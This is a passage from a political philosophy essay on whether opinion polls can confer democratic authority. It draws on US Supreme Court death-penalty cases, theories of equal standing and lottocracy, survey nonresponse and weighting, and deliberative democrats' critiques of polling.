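In one version, the law refers to the next survey by some commercial pollster, and the respondents don't know about the law. Many countries have a similar kind of law that raises pensions in line with a price index. Shoppers affect the index whenever they buy bread, but no one thinks they authorized the increase. Parliament authorized it and used the index as a trigger. Under this version of the kidney law, parliament would likewise be the only source of the ban's authority, and the poll would be a measurement that triggered the ban.

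In another version, the national statistics office draws a random sample of 1,000 adults and tells each of them that the majority's answer will become law. These people would know the effect of their answers and could choose them to produce that effect. They would be voting, and Gallup's sampling referendum would be a real referendum with a very small electorate. Mongolia's law on deliberative polling does not go this far, since parliament still votes on the constitutional amendments that poll participants consider.

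If a law made the decision of a sample of 1,000 people binding, that decision would get its authority from the law. But an ordinary vote also has its effect only because of electoral law, so this alone cannot show that the sample's decision is inferior to an election. The more important difference is that parliament got its power from an election open to all adults, and it would be lending part of that power to the sample. It could repeal the law if the arrangement worked badly. Whether parliament may let 1,000 people make a decision that millions must obey is a question about equal standing, which the law's existence doesn't settle.

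The argument therefore shows that respondents to polls as pollsters now conduct them authorize nothing, but it leaves open whether another kind of poll could authorize something. It also rules out treating a poll as binding after people have answered it, because they might have answered differently had they known that something depended on their answers. To recreate this pressure, a 1989 poll in New York asked respondents to imagine that they were the last juror to decide whether a murderer with an intellectual disability would die. Eighty-two percent opposed a death sentence, but their answers could not affect any actual sentence.

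### Polls and statutes in the death-penalty cases

That New York poll later became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case. The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the Court interprets it by "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society." To determine what those standards are, the justices rely mainly on legislation and, to a lesser extent, on the sentences juries impose. Lawyers for prisoners have asked them to consider polls as well.

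The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Penry v. Lynaugh* on June 26, 1989. A Texas prisoner had argued that the Eighth Amendment forbade executing people with intellectual disabilities, whom the law then called mentally retarded. He cited polls from Texas, Florida and Georgia in which 73, 71 and 66 percent opposed such executions. In the Texas poll, 86 percent supported the death penalty in general. A majority of the justices found insufficient evidence of a national consensus, because only Georgia and Maryland had passed laws against the practice and 14 other states had no death penalty. They wrote that the public feeling shown in the polls "may ultimately find expression in legislation," which they could rely on.

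In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was constitutional to execute two prisoners who had committed murder at 16 and 17. Of the 37 states with a death penalty, 15 exempted 16-year-olds and 12 exempted 17-year-olds, which the majority thought too few to show a national consensus against such executions. Justice Antonin Scalia went further and refused to rest constitutional law on "such uncertain foundations" as polls and the positions of interest groups. He wrote that a consensus strong enough to bind every legislature must appear in laws, and in the application of laws, that the people have approved.

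Only three other justices joined that part of Scalia's opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court. O'Connor (1989), in *Stanford v. Kentucky*, cast the fifth vote for the result but did not join that part. She declined because it also denied the Court's duty to judge for itself whether a punishment is proportionate to the offender's blame, and she did not defend polls.

The question about intellectual disability came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002). A Virginia jury had sentenced Daryl Atkins, who had an IQ of 59, to death for a murder during a robbery. The justices held, six to three, that the Eighth Amendment forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion relied mainly on the number of states that had banned the practice since 1989 and on the fact that none had moved the other way. It then considered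 the purposes of punishment and found no reason to disagree with those states.

In *Atkins*, polls appear only in a footnote, alongside the views of professional bodies, religious groups and other countries. Justice Stevens wrote that polling data showed a widespread consensus, even among supporters of the death penalty, that executing people with intellectual disabilities is wrong. He called these factors "by no means dispositive" but thought their agreement with the legislation supported the Court's conclusion. *Atkins* thus allows a poll to corroborate statutes, but leaves open how much a poll would count if it conflicted with them.

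Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that the footnote should not have mentioned polls at all. He thought only legislation and jury sentences could show what Americans consider decent. In his view, judges should give polls no weight if a state's elected representatives had not found them persuasive enough to change the law. Eighteen states had recently passed bans, but 20, including Virginia, still left the matter to judges and juries in each case.

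Rehnquist also attacked the quality of the polls and printed all 27 results in an appendix. None of the results came with a description of the target population or the sampling method. In some cases the Court didn't know who had conducted the poll. Most of the questions were categorical, so the answers could not show whether a respondent might accept execution in rare cases. He thought anyone who wanted to rely on such surveys should introduce them at trial, where lawyers could cross-examine their sponsors.

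The appendix supports some of these criticisms more than others. It gives no question wording for the three polls whose figures match those in *Penry*, and it names Amnesty International, which campaigns against the death penalty, as the source of the Florida poll. In a 1999 national survey, 58 percent favored prohibiting the death penalty for defendants with intellectual disabilities, but 72 percent said that as jurors they would be less likely to support it for a defendant with a serious mental impairment. On the other hand, three of the polls let respondents say that such executions could be acceptable depending on the circumstances, and majorities of 65, 61 and 56 percent still said that they never were. In all 27 results, a majority of between 56 and 83.5 percent gave the answer more favorable to the defendant. That is fairly good evidence that most Americans disliked the practice, though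 it can't show that opposition was as strong in Virginia as elsewhere.

The two cases also show how little the polls contributed to the outcome. In Texas, 73 percent opposed such executions in 1988 and 66 percent did in 2001. The wording may have differed, so opposition did not necessarily fall, but there is no sign that it grew. Over the same period the number of states with bans rose from two to 18, and the Court changed its mind. Polls had failed to establish a consensus in *Penry*, but the Court accepted them as supporting evidence in *Atkins* once enough legislatures had acted.

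### What the standards are standards of

Better polling would resolve Rehnquist's complaints about sampling and wording, but not his claim that only laws and verdicts count. That claim depends on what "standards of decency" means. If the phrase refers to what Americans believe, a good poll is direct evidence of the standards, while a statute is indirect evidence and can outlast the beliefs behind it. In *Atkins*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that New Hampshire and New Jersey still authorized executions but had carried out none in decades, so their legislators had little reason to pass an exemption. If the phrase refers to what Americans have decided through their institutions, even a perfect poll is irrelevant, just as a perfect prediction of an election can't replace the election.

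The Eighth Amendment limits what legislatures may do, yet Rehnquist would measure that limit by what legislatures do. Justice William Brennan made this complaint in his dissent in *Stanford*. Scalia replied that the Constitution also limits the Court, and that justices who relied on their own sense of proportion would be "a committee of philosopher-kings." Polls are independent of both legislators and judges, but they report the views of a majority, and the amendment also protects prisoners against majorities. A court that upheld a cruel punishment because 70 percent of respondents approved of it would have misunderstood the amendment, although it could properly use the same poll to learn about current beliefs.

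FindLaw's *Eighth Amendment Mathematics Part Two* gives a further reason to admit polls as evidence. Once the Court has barred a punishment, states can no longer impose it, so the usual evidence of laws and sentences can't show that the public favors it again. Polls would be one of the few remaining signs, along with nonbinding resolutions and laws written to take effect later. Opponents of *Atkins* might therefore need the kind of evidence its dissenters wanted to exclude. Even then, a poll favoring the executions *Atkins* barred would not restore any state's power to carry them out. The justices would have to overrule the case.

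The Court has reversed itself on the death penalty before, when it overruled *Stanford* in 2005 and exempted everyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. The current Court may move in the opposite direction. Steiker (2026) expects it to keep pulling back, perhaps dramatically, from constitutional limits on the punishment.

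## Equal standing: an equal chance to be asked and an equal say

If parliament told 1,000 randomly selected adults that their majority answer would become law, millions of others would have to obey a law they had no part in making. A defender could reply that everyone had the same chance of being chosen. Verba thought that an equal chance of inclusion gives citizens an equal voice, and Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes his description of the sample survey as "rigorously egalitarian."

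But an equal chance of getting a say is different from an equal say. A reading group of twenty people can choose its next book by a vote, in which every member has a say, or it can draw one member's name and let that person choose, which gives each member a 1 in 20 chance of a say. The group may not mind drawing names, because members get frequent chances to be picked. If it draws a name every week, each member has a 93 percent chance of choosing at least once in a year.

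### The odds of selection

In a national poll, turns hardly ever come round. Take a country with 250 million adults, slightly fewer than the United States has. If a pollster interviews 1,000 of them, each adult's chance of selection is 1 in 250,000. If the pollster draws a fresh sample for each of 1,000 polls, the chance of appearing in at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/250,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.004

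That is about 0.4 percent, so 996 of every 1,000 adults would never hear from the pollster. Even a new poll every day for sixty years would reach only about 8 percent of people who were adults for the whole period.

Before the sample is drawn, Gallup's sampling referendum gives each adult the same expected share of the result as a referendum in which every adult votes. Although each adult has only a 1 in 250,000 chance of being asked, each person asked supplies a thousandth of the result, so the expected share is 1 in 250 million. After the draw, though, 1,000 people have a thousandth each and the other 249,999,000 have nothing. Whether the people left out have a complaint depends on why an equal say is worth having.

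### Equality that people can see

Christiano's answer starts from the fact that members of a society disagree about justice, and therefore about which laws treat them as equals. One citizen may think that a wealth tax treats people as equals, while another thinks it singles out the rich. A government can't settle this disagreement by passing the laws it believes to be just, because half the country may see those laws as unequal treatment. Christiano holds that each person has a fundamental interest in having her judgment respected when people disagree about justice. He concludes that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, which he calls public equality. Citizens who lose the vote on the tax can still see that their votes counted as much as the winners' did. Public equality also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and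 a minimum of economic resources.

In one of Christiano's examples, a legislature forbids a single citizen, who has done nothing wrong, to vote in an election or two. The missing ballot would almost certainly not change the result, but he thinks such a clear violation of this principle, though small, can justify overturning the legislature's decision. That would be hard to explain if a vote mattered only for its effect on the result.

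The legislature in the example singles out one citizen. Government by poll leaves out almost everybody, but it does so by random draw, so a woman who isn't in the sample can't say that her society ranks her below the people who are. She has more reason to complain that she can't see for herself that she was treated equally. A voter knows that she and her neighbor each have one vote, but when a ministry announces that 62 percent of a sample want to ban payment for kidneys, a woman outside the sample has to trust that the pollster could have picked her.

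The ministry could remove some of this doubt by drawing the names in public, as lotteries do. She would then see that she had an equal chance, but she would also see officials ask for other people's judgment and not hers. If the point of an equal say is respect for each person's judgment, a visibly fair draw still falls short. Christiano was writing about assemblies and elections, so applying his argument to polls is open to challenge. Some critics also reject an earlier step. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* argues that a two-stage system of plural voting, in which voting rights are unequal, could satisfy his demands for both publicity and equality. If so, public equality may not require equal votes, and a public lottery might be good enough.

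### Influence and social rank

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, defends democracy as a protection against social inferiority. A servant whose employer never gives an unreasonable order is still the employer's subordinate, and Kolodny thinks such relations are objectionable even when nobody is materially worse off. Laws are commands that people can't easily escape. If some citizens had more opportunity than others to influence the laws, everyone else would live under the direction of superiors. When all citizens have an equal opportunity for influence, they can obey the law without being anyone's inferior.

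Poll respondents hardly count as superior to other citizens. They are anonymous, their interviews last a few minutes, and afterwards they have no more power than anyone else. The sponsor who pays for a poll, the pollster who writes the questions and the official who decides whether to act on the results have more lasting advantages, because they can do the same again next month with a new sample. A country governed by polls could therefore treat all its respondents alike and still have a ruling group, made up of the people who run the polls and interpret them.

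Respondents also influence decisions without making them. *On Having an Equal Say* gives the example of an expert witness whose testimony may determine a jury's verdict. The jurors still reach the verdict, because only they have recognized power to decide. A respondent whose answer helps persuade a minister is in the same position as the witness.

Philosophers disagree about whether this approach works. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* says that some defenders of the approach reason from valuable personal relationships in which people share authority equally, and others from the judgment that unequal power is objectionable in itself. It argues that neither version succeeds on its own. So someone who rejects government by poll on Kolodny's grounds relies on a contested theory, as does someone who relies on Christiano.

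### One answer that counts for two

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but people don't accept invitations at the same rate. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the respondents. The pollster corrects this by giving each response a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the respondents.

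| Group | Population | Respondents | Weight | People per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50 million (20%) | 100 (10%) | 20 / 10 = 2 | 500,000 |
| 30 and over | 200 million (80%) | 900 (90%) | 80 / 90 ≈ 0.89 | about 222,000 |

An answer from someone under 30 now counts 2.25 times as much as an answer from anyone older. This is usually an improvement for measuring opinion. If 70 percent of the younger respondents and 40 percent of the older ones favor a policy, the raw result is 43 percent in favor and the weighted result is 46 percent. The weighted figure is right as long as the respondents in each age group resemble the rest of that group.

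Weighting votes by age would be unacceptable in an election. If a returning officer noticed that few young people had voted and multiplied their ballots by 2.25, the new totals might well be closer to what the adult population wants. But the officer would be dismissed, and older voters would object that each of their ballots had counted for less than half as much as a younger voter's.

Weighting can give age groups an equal say on average, but it doesn't give each person in them an equal say. Before weighting, an adult under 30 had a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending up among the respondents, compared with about 1 in 222,000 for an older adult. Multiplying each chance by the weight gives 1 in 250,000 for both groups. But when a young man hangs up on the interviewer, his share of the result passes to young people who did respond, and their views may be very different from his. Landa and Pevnick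 (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, raise the same problem about citizens who decline to serve in a randomly selected assembly. Organizers can replace them with people of the same demographic type, but those who agree to serve may be less afraid of risk, more eager for fame or more interested in public affairs.

### Who drops out

Most of the people pollsters select for a random sample don't respond, so they have no part in the result. The response rate of the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys was already falling before 2008 and had dropped to 6 percent by 2018. At that rate, a pollster has to select nearly 17,000 people to get 1,000 respondents. The results may still be accurate, since the people who respond may think much like those who don't.

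*The Phantom Respondents* (Brehm, 1993) treats this as a question about representation as well as statistics. If polls have become a way of representing the public to its leaders, it matters who is missing from them. The finding that Verba cited suggests that the missing people need not be the poor.

Some people agree to an interview and then answer "don't know." Toff points out in *Rethinking the Role of Public Opinion Polls in American Democracy* that reports on support for a policy often leave these people out. He cites the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that disadvantaged people withhold answers more often than others do. Berinsky argued in *Silent Voices* (2004) that polls about welfare give too much weight to its opponents, because people with little money and education tend to favor welfare programs but find it harder to form a definite opinion about them.

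This can reverse a majority. In a country where half the adults are poor, a pollster asks 500 poor people and 500 better-off people about raising housing benefits. All of the better-off people answer, 200 in favor and 300 against. Half of the poor people say they don't know, and the other 250 divide 160 to 90 in favor. Among those with an opinion, the increase loses by 390 to 360. If the 250 who didn't know had divided as the other poor respondents did, it would have won by 520 to 480. Weighting the sample by income wouldn't help, because the sample already contains the right proportion of poor people. The pollster could estimate the missing answers, but would then be reporting opinions that nobody had expressed.

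Althaus argues that political knowledge is so unevenly distributed that poll results can reflect the opinions of some groups more than those of others. A nurse who doesn't know which party supports a bill, for example, may have to guess which answer fits her interests. Pollsters who treat respondents equally also can't ensure that politicians will. Toff reports Martin Gilens's finding that politicians defer much more to the opinions of the most affluent Americans than to those of the middle class and the poor.

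### Who counts as the public

Before drawing a sample, someone has to decide which population it should represent. In an election, the law defines who can vote. Verba (2003), in *Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?*, mentions disputes in the United States over convicted felons, who in some states lose the vote for life, and over noncitizens who have lived in the country for a long time. But the rule is public, and voters can go to court if officials wrongly strike them off the register.

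A pollster makes the same choice privately. Toff notes that most election polls cover only registered voters who are likely to vote, and that some concentrate on undecided voters. That makes sense for predicting an election, but less sense for a poll on whether to ban payment for kidneys. Poor people are less likely to vote and more likely to need the money, so a poll of likely voters would underrepresent the people a ban would affect most. Anyone the pollster left out would have no register to check or official to complain to.

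The sponsor's control over the questions, which worried Verba, is also a problem for equal standing, because respondents may have equal weight in answering a question that one lobby wrote. Voters who dislike all the candidates can legally put forward one of their own, though this takes money and effort and they will probably lose. But respondents who think the pollster has asked the wrong question can only refuse to answer it.

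### Unequal votes

Elections are also unequal, so defenders of polls can fairly object when real polls are compared with ideal elections. California and Wyoming each elect two U.S. senators, although California has more than 60 times as many people. A weight of 2.25 is trivial by comparison. Turnout is unequal too, since people with more education and money participate more in politics. According to Althaus, Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 with 43 percent of the vote on a turnout of 55 percent, which means that about 76 percent of those eligible voted against him or stayed at home.

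The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks elections give citizens equal influence, but it does less to show that polls have the kind of equality that confers authority. Someone who objects to the Senate because a Wyoming voter counts for more than a California voter appeals to the principle that each citizen should have an equal vote. If the objection succeeds, it weakens the Senate's authority without strengthening a poll's.

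In his 2003 article, Verba distinguishes the equal right to take part from the capacity to use it, the voice that people actually exercise, and whether officials then listen and act. A low turnout is a failure of voice, and sometimes of capacity, as when a parent misses a town meeting because she can't afford a babysitter. She still has the right to take part, and a government could make it easier to use by paying for childcare. A random sample may produce a more equal voice than an election does, but it gives nobody a right to take part, because people can't insist that a polling firm interview them.

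### Selection by lot

Some democratic theorists deny that equality requires a vote for everyone. Guerrero (2025), in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, argues for "lottocracy," in which randomly selected citizens serve as legislators. Hélène Landemore, in *Open Democracy*, also wants such citizens to be central to government. She favors the ideal of "representing and being represented in turn" and proposes large, jury-like bodies that would define laws and policies.

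Their case starts from a real inequality in elections. Candidates need to stand out, which favors people with money, fame or charm. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a critical review of Guerrero's book, reports that the median member of Congress is more than twelve times as wealthy as the median American household. *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* adds that elected politicians' superior status undermines the equality of the citizens they represent. A lottery doesn't favor the rich or the charming. Jakobi's *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* (2019) concludes that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote.

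Guerrero's system, lottocracy, would have twenty legislatures of 450 members, each responsible for one area of policy. Every year a lottery would pick 3,000 new members for three-year terms. In a country of 250 million adults, a person's chance of serving at some point in sixty years would be about 1 in 1,400, far below the 8 percent chance of being in a daily poll. So anyone who rejects polls merely because the chance of being selected is small must also reject lottocracy.

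Guerrero's legislators, chosen by lottery, would earn at least $100,000 a year. They would help choose which proposals to consider, hear from experts and the people affected, discuss the proposals with one another, and then vote on laws. A poll respondent gets a fixed list of answers and has no power over what happens next. Jakobi's argument works only if the lottery is for political power, since an equal chance of something trivial does little for anyone's standing. An equal chance of being polled is mostly an equal chance to give officials information.

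The lottery's equality is disputed. Boston Review points out that someone living on a trust fund could take three years off more easily than someone caring for a sick grandparent, so an equal chance of selection would not be an equal chance of serving. Polls do better here because an interview takes only minutes and little effort. Landa and Pevnick argue that wealthy groups would still shape public opinion under a lottery, and could reward legislators with jobs when their terms ended. There is little reason to bribe anonymous poll respondents, since their answers decide nothing. But if those answers became law, an industry would have a strong reason to pay for an advertising campaign in the weeks before the poll.

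*Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra 2021) defends an "enfranchisement lottery", which is a closer parallel to polling. Only a random sample of otherwise eligible citizens, drawn before each election, could vote. They would learn about the candidates, perhaps in small discussion groups, and then choose the government. They would hold no office, and their power would end once they had voted.

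López-Guerra answers the worry about social rank by imagining a society that lets a few randomly selected people live as billionaires for a day. Nobody would regard them as superiors, because they would be ordinary citizens again the next morning and anyone else might be picked after them. He admits that voters, unlike these billionaires, make choices with lasting effects. But a non-voter could still tell a voter that only luck separated them and that their positions might be reversed at the next election. He also reports that Kolodny himself thinks selecting a representative by lot might be acceptable. He thinks critics still have to explain why social equality requires an equal opportunity to vote, rather than an equal chance of being selected to vote.

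Members of a reading group have a real prospect of a turn next time, but people in a country that samples 1,000 out of 250 million have almost no such prospect. López-Guerra doesn't specify a sample size, and a much larger sample would make the prospect more credible. His other point, that nobody has a stronger claim to be selected than anybody else, holds whatever the odds, but it isn't sufficient on its own. A thought experiment in Boston Review has a lottery pick legislators at the age of 18 and lets them serve for life. Everyone would have had an equal chance, but nearly everyone would then spend their lives under rulers they could not choose or replace. Polls avoid this problem among respondents, who hold any power they have for only a few minutes, but not among sponsors and officials, whom no lottery replaces.

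An equal chance of being polled might still not give people everything that voting does. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) describes "lottery voting," in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. Each person has an equal chance of influencing the result, though a smaller one than in a poll. But everyone has considered the options and submitted a judgment before the draw, whereas a poll selects people first, so most never have a judgment to submit. This difference should matter on Christiano's account, which grounds an equal say in respect for each person's judgment.

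The law that would bind a country to the answers of 1,000 adults is easier to accept if everyone else keeps the vote. People outside the sample could then take back its power by electing a parliament that would repeal both the ban on payment and the law behind it. Each of them could also see that her vote for parliament counted as much as her neighbor's, as Christiano requires. But the arrangement's claim to treat people as equals would depend on those votes, not on the poll. If polls replaced elections, even with a new poll every day, about 92 adults in 100 would go sixty years without a say in any law they had to obey.

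## Public reasoning: reported opinions and opinions tested in argument

Even if a ministry polled every adult in the country, so that everyone had a say, each person would still answer alone, choose from a fixed list and hear nothing from anyone who disagreed. A dialysis patient who wanted to buy a kidney could say she opposed a ban on payment, and the ministry would count her as an opponent, but no supporter of the ban would have to answer her argument. Deliberative democrats think this affects a decision's authority because, in their view, a majority may bind a minority only after the two sides have had to answer each other.

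### Justification among equals

The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave one of the best-known versions of this view in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). In a passage that Peter quotes in *Deliberative democracy*, Cohen describes a society whose members justify the terms they live under through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens." They must give reasons because they are equals. A general can order a private to march without explaining why, but someone who wants to use the law against an equal owes her a reason she could accept, and she has the same right to reply.

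The statement "Sixty-two percent of us disapprove" has no bearing on whether paying donors does any harm, so it gives the patient no argument to answer. But she can dispute the claim that "payment would push poor people into operations they later regret." She could reply that a waiting period would protect donors, or ask why poor people may take dangerous jobs on fishing boats. The ministry might still keep the ban, but it would have had to defend it against her arguments and might have changed some of the details.

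Cohen considers a decision legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. A passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) rules out having an official work out alone, perhaps with the help of a poll, what people would agree to, although the word "could" seems to allow this. Actual arrangements must give people grounds for confidence that joint reasoning will shape the use of power. They need free expression and association, and they can't have gross inequalities of power. The parties also must be unable to walk away from the result. A firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere is unlikely to let an argument about labor standards constrain it. The sponsor of a poll has a similar freedom, since he can ignore a result he dislikes or pay for another poll.

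Careful reasoning doesn't make a decision democratic, though. A committee of surgeons and ethicists might discuss payment for kidneys better than any parliament and still exclude everyone else from the decision. The philosopher Cristina Lafont tries to reconcile commitments to deliberation and democracy, but points out that nothing guarantees they will always be compatible.

### From public opinion to law

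In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes two stages by which arguments among citizens become law. People first argue in newspapers, associations and meetings, where nobody has the power to make binding decisions. Parliaments and courts, whose members have to answer for what they do, then take up some of these arguments, test them again under formal rules and turn a few into law. For example, patients might complain about deaths on the waiting list, doctors might dispute their figures, and a party might propose a bill. However much public support the bill has, nobody is obliged to obey it until parliament passes it.

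Habermas warned against confusing survey results with public opinion, which he did not think was a sum of views that isolated people express in private. He allowed that polls could reflect public opinion to some degree if a public debate about the issue had come first. Anne-Katrin Arnold, a communication scholar, reports that the field is deeply divided between researchers who follow Habermas and others who treat public opinion as a mere aggregate of individual expressions.

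The Italian political theorist Nadia Urbinati also separates opinion from decision, but she treats both as powers that citizens hold. Urbinati uses "will" for laws and the decisions of state institutions, and "opinion" for informal discussion and judgment (Bíba, 2024, *Democracy and Opinion*). *Debating representative democracy* (Invernizzi Accetti, Mulieri and colleagues, 2015) places voting and majority rule under will, and demonstrations and other public participation under opinion. Through opinion, citizens make claims, monitor institutions and propose alternatives. Opinion has no formal authority, and Urbinati wants the two powers to influence each other "without merging."

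Urbinati describes several ways in which democracies lose this balance. Populists try to make opinion identical with will, as a minister would by announcing that the 62 percent had already decided. Others treat opinion as a way to find objective truth, which is close to citing the 62 percent as proof that payment is wrong. She also worries about demagogues who reduce political argument to yes-or-no choices, a form that many poll questions share. On her account, a poll can still properly be one contribution to opinion among many, provided nobody treats it as a vote.

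### Blumer and Bourdieu against the pollsters

In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the sociologist Herbert Blumer accused pollsters of improving their technique without asking whether it suited their subject. He argued that society is organized into groups, such as unions, trade associations and farmers' organizations, whose leaders take positions on behalf of members who may be indifferent or even disagree. In his view, public opinion forms largely as these groups respond to one another. It reaches officials through letters, petitions, lobbies and meetings, and officials judge each view by the backing behind it.

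When a poll of a random sample reports opinion as a percentage, a legislator can't tell whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant laborer, whether he belongs to a group that will fight over the issue, or whether he will have forgotten it by next week.

Pollsters could defend their method by pointing to its success in predicting elections. Blumer replied that casting a ballot, like buying toothpaste, is the act of a separate individual, and that each ballot has the same weight. A sample of separate individuals should predict such acts well, but that doesn't show that the method works for a process in which people act through groups and have very different amounts of influence.

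Verba would have agreed with much of this description and seen it as the problem. If officials listen to whoever has the most backing, they will hear little from poor families on welfare. Blumer said he was describing how opinion works, not how it should work. He dismissed the wish to count everyone's opinion equally as a "dubious proposal for social reform." He defended that remark only in a footnote, where he argued that a referendum among people who are often indifferent is unlikely to produce good opinion. He preferred organizing people who realize they have an interest in an issue. But he allowed in the same footnote that such a referendum could be a "corrective supplement," which is close to what Verba wanted from surveys.

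Blumer's picture also includes argument between opponents, which counting opinions equally can't supply. When a union comes out against a bill, employers reply, and the union has to answer them or risk losing support, but nobody replies to a respondent who tells an interviewer that he opposes the bill.

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) challenged pollsters' assumptions that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree about which questions are worth asking. His evidence against the third assumption came from the files of French polling institutes. He and his colleagues found fewer than 20 questions about education from 1960 to 1963, but more than 200 from the period after May 1968, when student protests had made education a political problem. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary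 schools, but hardly ever whether schools should change the curriculum or the way they taught, which many parents might have thought more important.

Bourdieu also argued that respondents may answer a different question from the one the pollster intended. Upper-class respondents could treat a question about punishing children as political, while working-class respondents treated it as moral. Some American researchers had concluded from such answers that the working class was authoritarian. Bourdieu found that working-class respondents were stricter about relations between parents and children or between the sexes. But they were more favorable than richer people to teachers' strikes and to changes in the social order, so the conclusion depended on which questions a researcher picked. Someone who is misunderstood in conversation can explain what he meant, but a poll respondent usually never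 learns how the pollster interpreted his answer.

Bourdieu's lecture "Public Opinion Does Not Exist" makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. He denied only that public opinion exists in the form of a percentage, and he thought polls could be useful to social science if researchers took certain precautions. He objected most to the political use of that percentage, saying that politicians now claim to have public opinion on their side as they once claimed to have God.

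### Answers made up on the spot

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse published results from interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped coins. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on the question and made up an answer because an interviewer asked.

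Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, reply that the public's opinion can be stable even if many individual answers are not. In American surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s, they found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of these, the overall result changed by less than 6 percentage points. Of the 556 significant changes, 44 percent were smaller than 10 points. Opinion swung back and forth within a few years on only 18 percent of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal such swings.

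A poll result can stay steady even when many respondents guess, because their guesses can cancel out. Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 people, 140 firmly favor a policy, 60 firmly oppose it, and the other 800 guess. If the guesses split evenly, the result is 540 to 460. A year later, all 800 could guess again and the result would still be close to 54 percent. A stable percentage is therefore compatible with what Converse found about individuals. Page and Shapiro answer that pure guessing would produce even splits on every question, while real results vary widely and reflect underlying values. That is good evidence that polls measure more than guesses, but it doesn't show how many respondents guessed on any particular question.

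Guesses also fail to cancel out if something pushes them in one direction. In a poll on paying kidney donors, suppose 140 of the 200 people with settled views think payment is acceptable and 60 think it is wrong. If the wording of the question leads 70 percent of the 800 guessers to say "wrong," 620 of the 1,000 respondents will give that answer. The pollster would report that 62 percent think payment is wrong, although most people who had thought about it considered it acceptable.

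Page and Shapiro also find that opinion responds sensibly to events. During recessions, fewer Americans want to spend money on the space program. As reports spread that thalidomide and rubella were causing birth defects, more people accepted legal abortion. Page and Shapiro argue that by the time pollsters conduct a national survey, experts, editorial writers and ordinary people have already debated the issue. If so, many polls would meet Habermas's condition.

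Part of Page and Shapiro's evidence for this is that reports of what experts and commentators say predict changes in opinion better than anything else in the news. But people may follow an expert because his reasons persuade them or merely because he is an expert, and Page and Shapiro admit that they can't tell which from their data. They also found that officials often mislead the public, especially about foreign affairs, and they see no democratic value in a government that responds to opinions it has manipulated. They still conclude that American government should be more responsive to the public. Their findings give officials good reason to take polls seriously, but most of the testing of opinions that Page and Shapiro describe takes place among people who appear in the news.

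### Three aims and one budget

Page and Shapiro write that the preferences of majorities usually fit together well enough for one sensible person to hold them all. But they acknowledge in a note that most surveys ask whether people favor a single policy, not how they rank whole packages of policies, so the data can't show whether any package would defeat all the others.

A hypothetical country collects $100 billion in taxes and spends $100 billion on services. Its government could cut taxes by $10 billion, keep services as they are, or balance the budget, and it can achieve any two of these aims but not all three. The population is split into three equal blocs, each of which wants two of them.

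| Bloc | Cut taxes | Keep services | Balance the budget | What the bloc accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | A deficit of $10 billion |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Taxes at their present level |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Service cuts of $10 billion |
| Support | two-thirds | two-thirds | two-thirds | |

A pollster who asks about each aim will report that 67 percent want lower taxes, 67 percent want to keep services and 67 percent want a balanced budget. No budget could satisfy all three majorities. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Nobody has made a mistake, since each bloc's own position is possible, so educating the respondents would not necessarily help. None of them ever has to resolve the conflict between the majorities.

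The pollster could ask about complete packages instead, but each would get a third of the first choices. Comparing them in pairs may not help either. Suppose bloc A ranks the deficit first, present taxes second and service cuts third. Bloc B ranks present taxes first, then service cuts, then the deficit. Bloc C ranks service cuts first, then the deficit, then present taxes. The deficit beats present taxes, present taxes beat service cuts, and service cuts beat the deficit, each by two blocs to one, so no package beats both of the others. Page and Shapiro doubt that such cycles matter much in practice, because assemblies that decide by majority rule keep producing fairly stable policies.

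Assemblies, however, have to agree on one budget. If the three blocs elected three parties of equal size, parliament would have the same disagreement, and two of the parties would have to make a deal. Parties A and B might agree to keep both taxes and services where they are. Party A's leaders would then have to explain to their supporters why they gave up the tax cut. Parliament could just as easily have made a different deal, and many voters may hate this one, but the government can carry it out.

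### Voters do not give reasons either

If poll respondents lack authority because they don't have to give reasons, voters seem to lack it as well. A voter casts her ballot in secret, owes nobody an explanation, and may choose a candidate because he is tall. Bourdieu thought that elections shared the faults of polls, since a single vote combines what it would take two hundred questions to understand, and candidates blur their differences to win over the undecided.

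Deliberative democrats can answer that the duty to give reasons falls on the process as a whole and not on each ballot. The secret ballot protects voters from pressure, such as from an employer who wants to know how a worker voted. Before election day, candidates attack each other's plans in public, and journalists ask how the candidates would pay for those plans. Afterwards, the winners have to write laws that fit together, while an opposition looks for flaws in them.

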